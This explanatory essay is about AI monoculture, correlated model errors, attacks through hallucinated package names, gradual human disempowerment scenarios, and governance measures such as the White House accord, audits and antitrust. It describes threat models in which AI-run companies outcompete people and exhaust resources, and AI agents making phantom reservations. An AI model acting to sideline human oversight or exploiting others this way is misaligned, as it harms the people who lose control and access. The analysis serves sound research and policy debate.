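In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An employer that chooses a different AI supplier from its rivals may therefore get a much less independent opinion than it expects.

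### Similar answers to open questions

Models may also give similar answers when no answer is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 language models using 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. When pairs of answers from different models were scored for similarity in meaning, with 1 for identical answers, the averages were between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

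Jiang and colleagues described the time metaphors as forming just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea and many rare ones. About 80 per cent of the answers compared time to a river and 14 per cent mentioned a weaver, with some answers offering several metaphors. Of the 12 topics they tried, time also drew some of the least varied answers.

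Their more important criticism is that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues found that when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, the pair still scored above 0.8 in 20 to 32 per cent of cases. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper to say that unrelated answers are not a proper baseline.

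Neither study gave people the same requests, but other studies have compared models with people. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports the same for simple choices when nobody had a reason to agree or differ. The similarity is therefore probably real, although its size is uncertain.

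It is less clear how much this matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that AI coding assistants appeared to standardise programmers' style and arbitrary defaults, such as using 42 as the starting number for a random number generator. The programmers still solved problems in diverse ways. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for concern about writing. In its model, each writer gains from conforming but ignores the value of her distinctive style to others, so writers as a group can conform too much.

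### One fault in many places

Shared errors can also give an attacker a single way into many organisations. Programmers often download packages of ready-made software from public registries, and AI models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models and found 104 package names that all five had invented. An attacker could register one of these names and publish harmful code under it, which users of any of the five models might then install.

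At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted harmful software. But the study did not find that publishing invented names made people register them sooner. The danger also depends on which names outsiders can register. These findings are evidence of a shared weakness, but they do not show that an attack has succeeded by exploiting it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan mention a real failure from before language models. They quote the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argued that lenders had come to assess credit in similar ways, and that these methods failed together when economic conditions changed. Each lender could have had good reason to use the standard method, since it would have worked well in the conditions lenders knew.

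### Who gains when employers share an algorithm

The argument about repeated rejection leaves out the number of jobs. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs and the employers fill them all, 500 people will go without one, whether or not the employers share an algorithm. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) modelled a market with a fixed number of jobs and found that a shared algorithm makes applicants better off on average. With a shared algorithm, an applicant who scores high enough for one firm scores high enough for all, so she can choose her favourite. If the firms judge separately, she may get only one offer, from a firm she likes less.

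Firms do worse when they share an algorithm, because separate judgments give able people more chances to stand out. When many firms judge separately and extreme errors are rare, almost all the people they hire are the best candidates. A shared algorithm leaves the same number of people without jobs, but more of them are people the firms would have wanted had they known their true ability.

Sharing a model also reduces the advantage of applying widely. Kim and colleagues simulated this using real CVs. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked applicants at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same language model.

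In the same simulations, firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different developer, even though these models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, accept Peng and Garg's point about exclusion and extend it to loans and university places. Their defence is weaker for things that are not scarce, such as bank accounts. If every bank used the same fraud filter, a customer it wrongly flagged might be unable to open an account anywhere, and nobody else would gain an account as a result.

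They also argue that discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many. A single system can also combine several opinions. In the example of the two firms, a shared list that drew on both reviewers and the algorithm would miss the outstanding applicant only if all three did, which happens about 3 per cent of the time. Combined systems also did better than separate ones in Hedden and Raghavan's simulations. But both reviewers would have to assess every applicant, and employers flooded with AI-written applications buy algorithms to avoid that work.

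### When diversity is worth a loss of accuracy

Separate judgments have an advantage over a shared algorithm only if their errors differ enough. The two human reviewers in the example beat the algorithm by 84 per cent to 80 because their errors are independent, so the second reviewer misses the applicant in 40 per cent of the cases that the first one missed. If that figure rose to 50 per cent, the advantage would disappear. The correlation between the reviewers' errors would then be about 0.17, well within the range that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives for human forecasters.

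The loss of accuracy must also be small relative to the number of separate opinions. Two independent reviewers who are each right 60 per cent of the time cannot match an algorithm that is right 90 per cent of the time, but five could, because at least one of them would recognise the applicant 99 per cent of the time.

Using different models helps only when more than one opinion can affect the same case. A rejected applicant can try another firm, but a patient with a broken wrist usually sees one doctor. If each hospital used a different model to read X-rays, different patients would be misdiagnosed, but the number of errors wouldn't fall unless someone checked one model's reading against another's.

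Using different models may still be worthwhile as protection against simultaneous failure. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a separate model with a 1 per cent yearly risk of breaking down. On average, one hospital loses its model each year. If they all share a better-tested model with a 0.5 per cent risk, the average falls to 0.5 a year, but all 100 lose it together. Separate models are better only if a breakdown does more than twice as much harm per hospital when it happens everywhere at once. This could be true of emergency care, where patients can usually go to another hospital if only one has a breakdown.

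Hedden and Raghavan think diversity is most valuable where people still have to discover which options are good. If the first few recruiters ignore an excellent candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it before anyone discovers how good she is. If five independent platforms each had a 10 per cent chance of making this mistake, all five would make it only once in 100,000 cases. The advantage of diversity shrinks if a single platform deliberately shows some unproven candidates, as Hedden and Raghavan say most large platforms do.

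Diversity does not always reduce accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, although standard training often fails to produce this variety. Firms may also preserve some diversity out of self-interest, since an employer that searches where others do not can find good people the others missed. Partly for this reason, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that shared algorithms do not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. But self-interest does not always preserve enough diversity. In the example of the two firms, a firm that returned to its own reviewer would raise the applicant's chance of being hired from 80 to 92 per cent but lower its own chance of hiring her from 40 to 36 per cent.

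## The argument that people could gradually lose influence

Employers that keep human reviewers can fall behind rivals that use an algorithm, and some researchers expect the same pressure on almost every decision people now make. Each firm or government would have good reasons to hand one more task to AI, and after enough of these decisions people could no longer steer the economy, culture or the state, even if no AI system had seized power.

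### Critch's production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, an essay from 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. His story then runs as follows:

1. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so nearly all of them automate.
2. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction and utilities, make deals fastest and trade mainly with one another. In time they need nothing from companies outside this "production web".
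3. They replace their staff, who receive generous retirement packages, and sell people plentiful goods at very low prices.
4. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing. Courts that look for harm to consumers find none.
5. By the time people agree that the companies are acting against their long-term interests, everyone depends on them. The companies slowly use up farmland, drinking water and other things that people need and machines do not, until nobody can survive.

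Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who carries out each step.

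His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member. In the same way, repairing or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little if a rival's AI took its place.

Critch names a mechanism, selection among competing companies, and does not treat the process as an agent with wishes. In these respects his account differs from the functional explanations that Elster criticised, though it may sound like them. However, he assumes in his stories that selection would be strong enough to produce this ending, and does not show that it would be.

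### Five premises

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to culture and government, and ask why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is that institutions cannot work without people. A government needs people to pay their taxes, mostly without being forced, and it needs soldiers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because we have never seen an institution without it.

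Their argument rests on five premises:

1. Institutions have served people partly because they needed people's labour and consent.
2. AI reduces that need.
3. Competition punishes those who keep people involved.
4. Lost influence in one area leads to further losses in others.
5. Correction becomes harder with time.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, the milder one, people may be richer than today but decide less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues also quote a 2024 essay in which Critch says he believes there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction through a gradual handover to AGI.

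Absolute disempowerment would be worse by almost everyone's own standards. It would also involve an externality, since a company that replaces a manager with AI keeps the whole saving while society bears the loss of human influence. A milder loss of influence is harder to classify, because someone who cares mostly about comfort might welcome it. The objection to it depends on the value of self-government, and it would be a case of efficient procedures undermining values.

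### Owners and voters

People can keep legal control without being useful. A retired shareholder does no work for a company but can still vote at its annual meeting, and a pensioner's vote in an election counts as much as a worker's. If the law continues to recognise only people as owners and voters, they could keep this control while AI does all the work on their behalf.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is a legal proposal for companies that AI systems would run and people would own. It relies partly on this kind of control, since an owner has little reason to let an AI spend the company's assets on the AI's own aims. But it also concedes that protection against other kinds of disempowerment would have to be political.

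Kulveit and colleagues doubt that legal rights would be enough. They point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Rulers of these states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less need to listen to everyone else. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. Norway is a counterexample, because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. But it had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them. There is no precedent to show how long they would last if AI also replaced the police and the army.

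Ownership is also an unreliable way to keep influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Aristocrats could keep all their land and still fall behind, because the new wealth came from factories. Most people today also own little capital, so even if owners did keep control of AI companies, the result would still be rule by a small group of people.

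### Past automation

Machines have taken over human work for two centuries without making people powerless. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour has received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, despite electricity, computers and the internet. Workers moved to tasks that machines could not do.

Proponents of this argument reply that earlier machines each replaced a narrow skill. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone has to decide which sums to do. AI might do both, along with any new work the displaced person would have moved to. This reply depends on AI becoming better or cheaper than people at nearly everything. If even a few essential tasks still required people, those who did them could bargain for high pay and a say in decisions, as dockers and miners once did.

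Steady wages would not rule out a gradual loss of influence. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while machines take over most tasks, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable. Wages then collapse shortly before automation is complete. In the labour market of 2026, hiring of young people in exposed jobs is weaker, but there is no general displacement. This is consistent with both the model's path and an ordinary adjustment.

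Under this argument, people could lose their influence even if they were fully compensated. This differs from Falk and Tsoukalas's layoff model, in which the problem disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost pay.

The equivalent claim about culture is that ideas used to need people to keep them alive. A creed that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could sustain one by writing for one another. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak because Sydney spread largely through people's fascination with it.

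### The price of keeping people involved

Critch's stories depend on inefficient companies losing to efficient ones. A commenter on his essay objects that large companies can survive for a long time while inefficient, and that customers may turn against companies that automate too much. Human oversight can also pay for itself. In Tsoy's model, travel agencies spend money on safety because their customers would punish mistakes.

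How quickly people would lose influence depends heavily on how much human oversight slows a company's growth. Suppose that companies with human oversight grow by 4 per cent a year and fully automated ones by 5 per cent, and that each group starts with half the market. After 20 years, the companies with oversight would still have 45 per cent of the market, which would leave voters a lot of time to act. If the gap in growth were as wide as the one between the cautious and fast firms in the earlier example of selection, they would have less than a fifth.

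Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to have a large advantage over human workers. AI systems work without rest, and a company can copy them in minutes, whereas a new employee needs years of training. Employers also have to pay workers at least the minimum wage and make social contributions for them, but they have few equivalent costs for AI. Above all, requiring a person to approve every decision slows a business to human speed.

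A company's reasons for keeping human oversight may also weaken as AI improves. Suppose it costs $1 to have a person check a decision, the checker catches every error, and an undetected error costs $100. Checking saves money only if the AI is wrong more than 1 per cent of the time. Once the error rate falls to 0.5 per cent, each check prevents an average loss of only $0.50, so a sensible manager stops checking. The checks also gave people some influence over the economy, but no customer pays the company for that.

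Teams that combine people and AI may feel this pressure before fully automated companies do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies disempowerment in the everyday use of language models, suggests that people will first have to compete with such teams. If the teams are more efficient, but their work expresses different values from those of people working alone, important work could gradually move away from human values while people are still doing it. Researchers could test this by giving the same assignments to both groups and comparing the results.

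### How losses might spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same connections that we usually expect to keep institutions in check. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion restrains governments, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence both the law and people's attitudes to smoking.

Attempts to repair one institution may also create problems in another. If AI takes people's jobs, a government can tax AI companies and use the money to support everyone. People would then keep their income but depend on the state for it, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. This would weaken their political influence after they had already lost economic influence.

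The best case against this argument comes from the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), who objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or status also organise in response. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them to organise. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social insurance, may cope better than the United States, so he expects different countries to follow different paths.

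This criticism is a persuasive reason to doubt that any decline would be smooth, but a less persuasive reason to expect people to keep their influence. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and he expects that people whose livelihoods depend on AI may form a powerful bloc to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments with AI-run surveillance and police could stop a revolt before it grew. They also fear that countries that limited AI would lose economic and military power to those that did not.

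### Whether more capable AI would help

AI that does what its users intend could help people reverse a loss of influence. It could warn a government that a policy would leave citizens powerless, or draft a treaty and check whether other countries were complying. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people in negotiations too fast for humans to follow. For gradual disempowerment to happen anyway, AI would have to be good enough to run the economy but fail to get its owners to change course.

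That can happen in a social dilemma, where foresight does not help. Suppose companies A and B each had a loyal adviser of unlimited intelligence. Each adviser would still recommend an early release, and both companies would end up worse off than if both had tested first.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*. They call AI "solipsistic" if its developers trained and tested it as though the world would not react to it. In their opening example, competing AI systems book restaurant tables for their users and learn to make phantom reservations. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Every system does what its designers asked, yet on a Friday evening fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get a meal.

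Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process through which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. No single system can bring this about by getting better at its own tasks. Greater capability may even make things worse, because the harder a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the sooner they change that behaviour.

Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a very capable system could predict such reactions, because its release would create unprecedented situations and people change their behavior when they know someone is forecasting it. There are also too many possible combinations of responses to calculate. Even a perfect forecast would not give the system the right to decide for everyone else, and people tend to resist decisions they had no say in.

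These are good reasons to think that capability does not guarantee cooperation. The stronger claim in the title depends partly on the paper's definitions, since the limiting case Trivedi and colleagues describe is an AI that can anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment. Their argument also allows that AI could help. If the two advisers could verify each other's test records, A and B could sign and enforce an agreement. In a coordination failure, where each side only needs reassurance, honest advisers might be enough.

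Such agreements may become less workable over time. Trivedi and colleagues describe radiologists who learn from an AI's annotations. The senior doctors lose skill through lack of practice, the junior ones learn to look for what the AI marks, and both miss the errors that the AI misses. Kulveit and colleagues expect students and employers to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will replace it, possibly years before it does. A hospital that later wanted its doctors to take over again might find that none of them could.

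### Observations for and against

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course and of any realistic way to regain it. Handing work to AI does not meet this definition as long as people keep the right to decide, can replace the system and have institutions able to change the arrangement. They also stress that evidence for one step of the argument does not support the whole argument. If each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 per cent.

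The table lists, for each premise, observations that would make it more or less credible. Several of these use measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as labour's share of income and the share of major business decisions that AI makes.

| Premise | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions served people because they needed them | Governments that live on taxes from AI profits weaken voting rights or public services | Such governments remain as responsive as others |
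| AI reduces the need for people | Labour's share of income falls far below 60 per cent and stays there | The share holds steady after AI can do most office work |
| Competition punishes human involvement | Companies that let AI make major decisions alone outgrow similar companies that do not | Companies with human oversight keep their market share without a law that requires it |
| Losses spread between areas | AI companies obtain weaker rules as their profits grow | Voters or courts impose limits that these companies oppose |
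| Correction becomes harder | Institutions try to take decisions back from AI and fail | They succeed at moderate cost |

Trivedi and colleagues warn against waiting for certainty, because a technology is often too entrenched to change by the time its harm is obvious. Attempts to reverse course are therefore especially informative, since they can reveal a problem early. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September 2026 was one such attempt, and it did no lasting damage that outsiders could see. But a research company can stop using a model more easily than a country could switch off the AI that collects its taxes.

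Other organisations could run such tests on purpose. A hospital could ask its radiologists to read a sample of old scans without AI every year, and track their error rates. If the radiologists got steadily worse, the hospital would be losing its ability to work without AI, even if patient care was improving.

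## Remedies and their side effects

A hospital that found its radiologists losing their skill would still have to choose a remedy. The right remedy for a collective failure depends on its cause, and a measure that fixes one kind of failure can have no effect on another.

| Cause | Remedy | What changes for the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Externality | Tax or legal liability | Harming others becomes expensive |
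| Coordination failure | Assurance and verification | It expects others to cooperate |
| One actor's restraint achieves little | Common rule | Neither it nor its rivals may take the harmful option |
| Many actors fail together | Diversity requirement | It must use a different system from others, or keep a second one |

Taxes and liability change the payoffs. Company A would test if it had to pay for B's accident losses as well as its own, and the tax on automated tasks works the same way.

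Verification changes what an actor expects others to do, without changing the payoffs. Suppose a government in the stag hunt between two states thinks its rival is only 20 per cent likely to hold back, below the one-third chance it needs to justify holding back itself. If inspections that would expose a secret programme raise its estimate to 70 per cent, it should now hold back. Inspections alone would not stop Company A from releasing early, because it gains by doing so whatever Company B does.

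A common rule takes the harmful option away from everyone. If the law required three months of testing, A and B would each get 6 without having to trust each other. Such a rule matters most where rivals carry on when one company stops, as they largely do in Gan's model.

Diversity may need a rule or a subsidy because a firm can lose by providing it. In the hiring example, an employer would lose by going back to its own reviewer. To guard against simultaneous failures, a regulator could require emergency departments to keep a second model from another developer. The regulator should first check that the two models tend to fail on different occasions, since models from different developers share many errors.

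### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Liability works poorly when an accident could cost more than the company owns. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose an early release adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. But a company worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $200 million. If the early release earns it $500 million, it will go ahead.

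Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive to test. An insurer able to cover the full damage would charge $1 billion more to a company that skipped its tests, so the company would prefer to test. This works only if the insurer can tell who has tested. If it can't, careful and careless companies pay the same premium, and an insured company loses even the $200 million incentive it had to be careful. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard.

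*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes some insurers that enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, and others that charged too little to win customers or encouraged box-checking. For AI, Trout favours a specialised insurer that covers a few large developers against catastrophes, ideally one the developers own together. Each owner would share the cost of the others' accidents and so have a reason to watch the others. He doubts that such an insurer would appear unless the law required developers to buy cover. Trout's employer is in the AI insurance business and has an interest in this conclusion, but it did not fund his research.

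### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

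1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

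The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of this is legally enforceable. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it created no new regulatory requirements. The accord also names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

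Such promises can still gain some legal force. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken privacy promises as consumer deception. It could try the same argument against a company that announced an audit and never carried it out.

Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab may still use as much computing power as it likes to make its models more capable, and a head start is worth as much as before. In his model, audits can reduce the danger only by leading labs to do more or better safety research. Safer AI models then make speed less dangerous, so the labs go faster, much as a driver with better brakes might, and this cancels part of the safety benefit.

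| Computing power each lab spends on safety | Spent on capability research in a race | Probability of catastrophe in a race | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

A fall from 75 to 54 per cent would be a large improvement, slightly larger than the one Gan finds when one lab slows down alone. But the accord doesn't require labs to spend five times as much on safety. The labs' reaction in the last row is also extreme, since it leaves no computing power for customers. That can happen only because serving customers earns labs nothing in Gan's model, so real companies would probably speed up less.

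Gan's model also leaves out what audits might reveal to rivals. Auditors who see unreleased models could give firms the early warning they need to sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Gan points out that the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. Requiring auditors to report sudden accelerations to the other signatories could therefore do more to slow the race than a fifth layer of internal control.

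The case for the accord is that rivals could agree on it. Its signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, and in The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'* (2026), Zuckerberg calls the accord "a start" that the whole industry could accept. Some of its aims do not depend on how fast companies move. Better controls, for example, can prevent errors like the one behind OpenAI's September pause. The text also leaves open whether the four layers could become law.

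AI Central's opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* objects that every signatory already had all four layers, and that the accord contained no deadlines or penalties. The first two objections now look weaker. The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it agreed dates with the companies. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" for the board committee to have met by then. Companies that already had all four layers fully in place would hardly have needed a deadline for hiring an auditor, although some may only have been formalising what they already did.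 There are still no penalties for missing a date.

### What binding rules change

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission can demand information, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

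These powers make carelessness more expensive. A developer with a turnover of 20 billion euros could face a fine of 600 million. If it thought it had a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine would be 120 million, so skipping a test that would delay a profitable release by a month might still pay. Being forced to withdraw a model is a stronger threat, because the developer would lose its European sales of that model. But the Act sets no limit on how fast developers may improve their models, and its duties apply mainly to models they put on the European market. A company could comply while still racing to build the next model for its own researchers.

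Illinois has a law requiring audits of AI developers. When audits are voluntary, a company that hires a demanding auditor pays more than its rivals and may have to explain embarrassing findings that those rivals never look for. A legal requirement reduces that disadvantage, but it does not by itself make a head start less valuable. How much safer the requirement makes the models depends on what a developer must do after a bad result.

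The US government also runs a voluntary review. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 2026 order asks developers to submit certain advanced models to federal agencies 30 days before release, so the agencies can find and repair security weaknesses that the models could exploit. A developer that takes part alone loses up to a month to its rivals, whereas the order of release stays the same if every developer takes part.

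### Why competition law gets in the way

Developers could set a common rule themselves by agreeing to slow down, but this might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements against their harms, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements competitors make solely to restrict output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a pact to slow AI development as one of these, in which case its safety purpose would be unlikely to save it.

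The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this type in 1978. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, claiming that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. Officials have mostly been sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes several current and former enforcers who think existing law permits genuine work on safety. OpenAI's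 chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Much of this dispute is about two kinds of agreement, one to share safety information and the other to slow development. Warning rival developers about a new way to break into models is close to sharing information on computer attacks, which the authorities declared generally acceptable in 2014. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. So the officials could be right that safety talks need no exemption, and Amodei could also be right that a slowdown needs one.

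Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious of a pact between AI developers to slow down. Like a price agreement between competing shops, it might benefit its members at their customers' expense, because customers would wait longer for better models while today's leaders kept their lead. Legislation avoids much of this problem, because companies can obey a legal limit on the pace of development without making an agreement with one another. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for such a limit.

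### Fishers who governed themselves

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases in which people who shared a resource made and enforced their own rules. In the inshore fishery at Alanya, Turkey, for example, about 100 fishers had quarrelled, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. After a decade of experiments, they settled on a system in which they list every usable location each September and draw lots for them. Each fisher then moves one place east every day until January, and one place west every day until May, so everyone gets a turn at the best spots.

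Cheating is easy to catch, so the fishers don't need to pay an inspector. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the fisher whose turn it is, and that fisher has a strong reason to object.

Ostrom compared successes with failures and identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share. In 2010 Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found good support for the conditions. AI developers fully meet few of them.

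| Ostrom's condition | Do AI developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly: a few companies lead, but no Chinese developer signed the accord |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Unclear, because methods of testing are still changing |
| Users can help to change the rules | Yes for the signatories, no for smaller developers |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Partly: auditors report to each company's own board |
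| Penalties that rise with repeated offences | No |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | No, the accord provides none |
| Freedom to organise | Doubtful for any agreement on speed |
| Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Hardly: the accord has no international level |

The missing penalties and shared monitoring are the easiest to supply. The signatories could agree that a company that fails an audit must explain itself to the others, and that one that fails twice must admit inspectors the others choose. A harder problem is that much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the industry, whereas fishers who exhaust a fishery lose their own living. Even developers who governed themselves perfectly might settle on a level of risk that suits only them. The fishers could also withstand ten years of mistakes, which may not be possible with AI.

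### Audits as rituals

Three of the accord's four layers check other checks. Michael Power, an accounting professor, described this pattern in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), after audits had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities.

His argument starts from the fact that an auditor cannot watch every operation in a hospital, so she examines the hospital's own system for controlling quality. The hospital responds by producing things she can examine, such as written procedures, signed forms and minutes of meetings. She can then certify that the system exists and that staff follow it, but not that patients are safer. After a scandal, it is also hard to say what a good audit would have found, so auditing is rarely discredited and people usually conclude that they need more of it.

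Power described two ways auditing can go wrong. An organisation may set up a separate department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else works as before. Or staff may organise their work around the audit and neglect whatever they cannot document. In an AI company, researchers might repeat a standard test that produces a clear record and drop an open-ended search for unknown dangers because it might produce nothing to show. This goal displacement would make the company less safe while making it look better managed.

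Power's account is more convincing about how this can happen than about how often it does, because he mainly interpreted British cases and did not measure outcomes. The danger is probably greater where nobody yet knows what good practice is. Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers who act too early on AI can entrench measures that do not work, although waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

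### Rules that protect large firms

Rules can also keep out competitors. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion and 10 per cent at one that earns $50 million. AI Central expects this effect if Congress turns the accord into law, because the signatories would have written rules that they already satisfied. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that a request for regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, a founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies".

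All these critics have a point about access. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller labs were unhappy about rules the government was discussing with the largest ones. But Gomez's company competes with the firms he criticises and would save money if the rules were weak.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, provides some evidence that regulation can increase market concentration. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the sites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent. Most of the overall change had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

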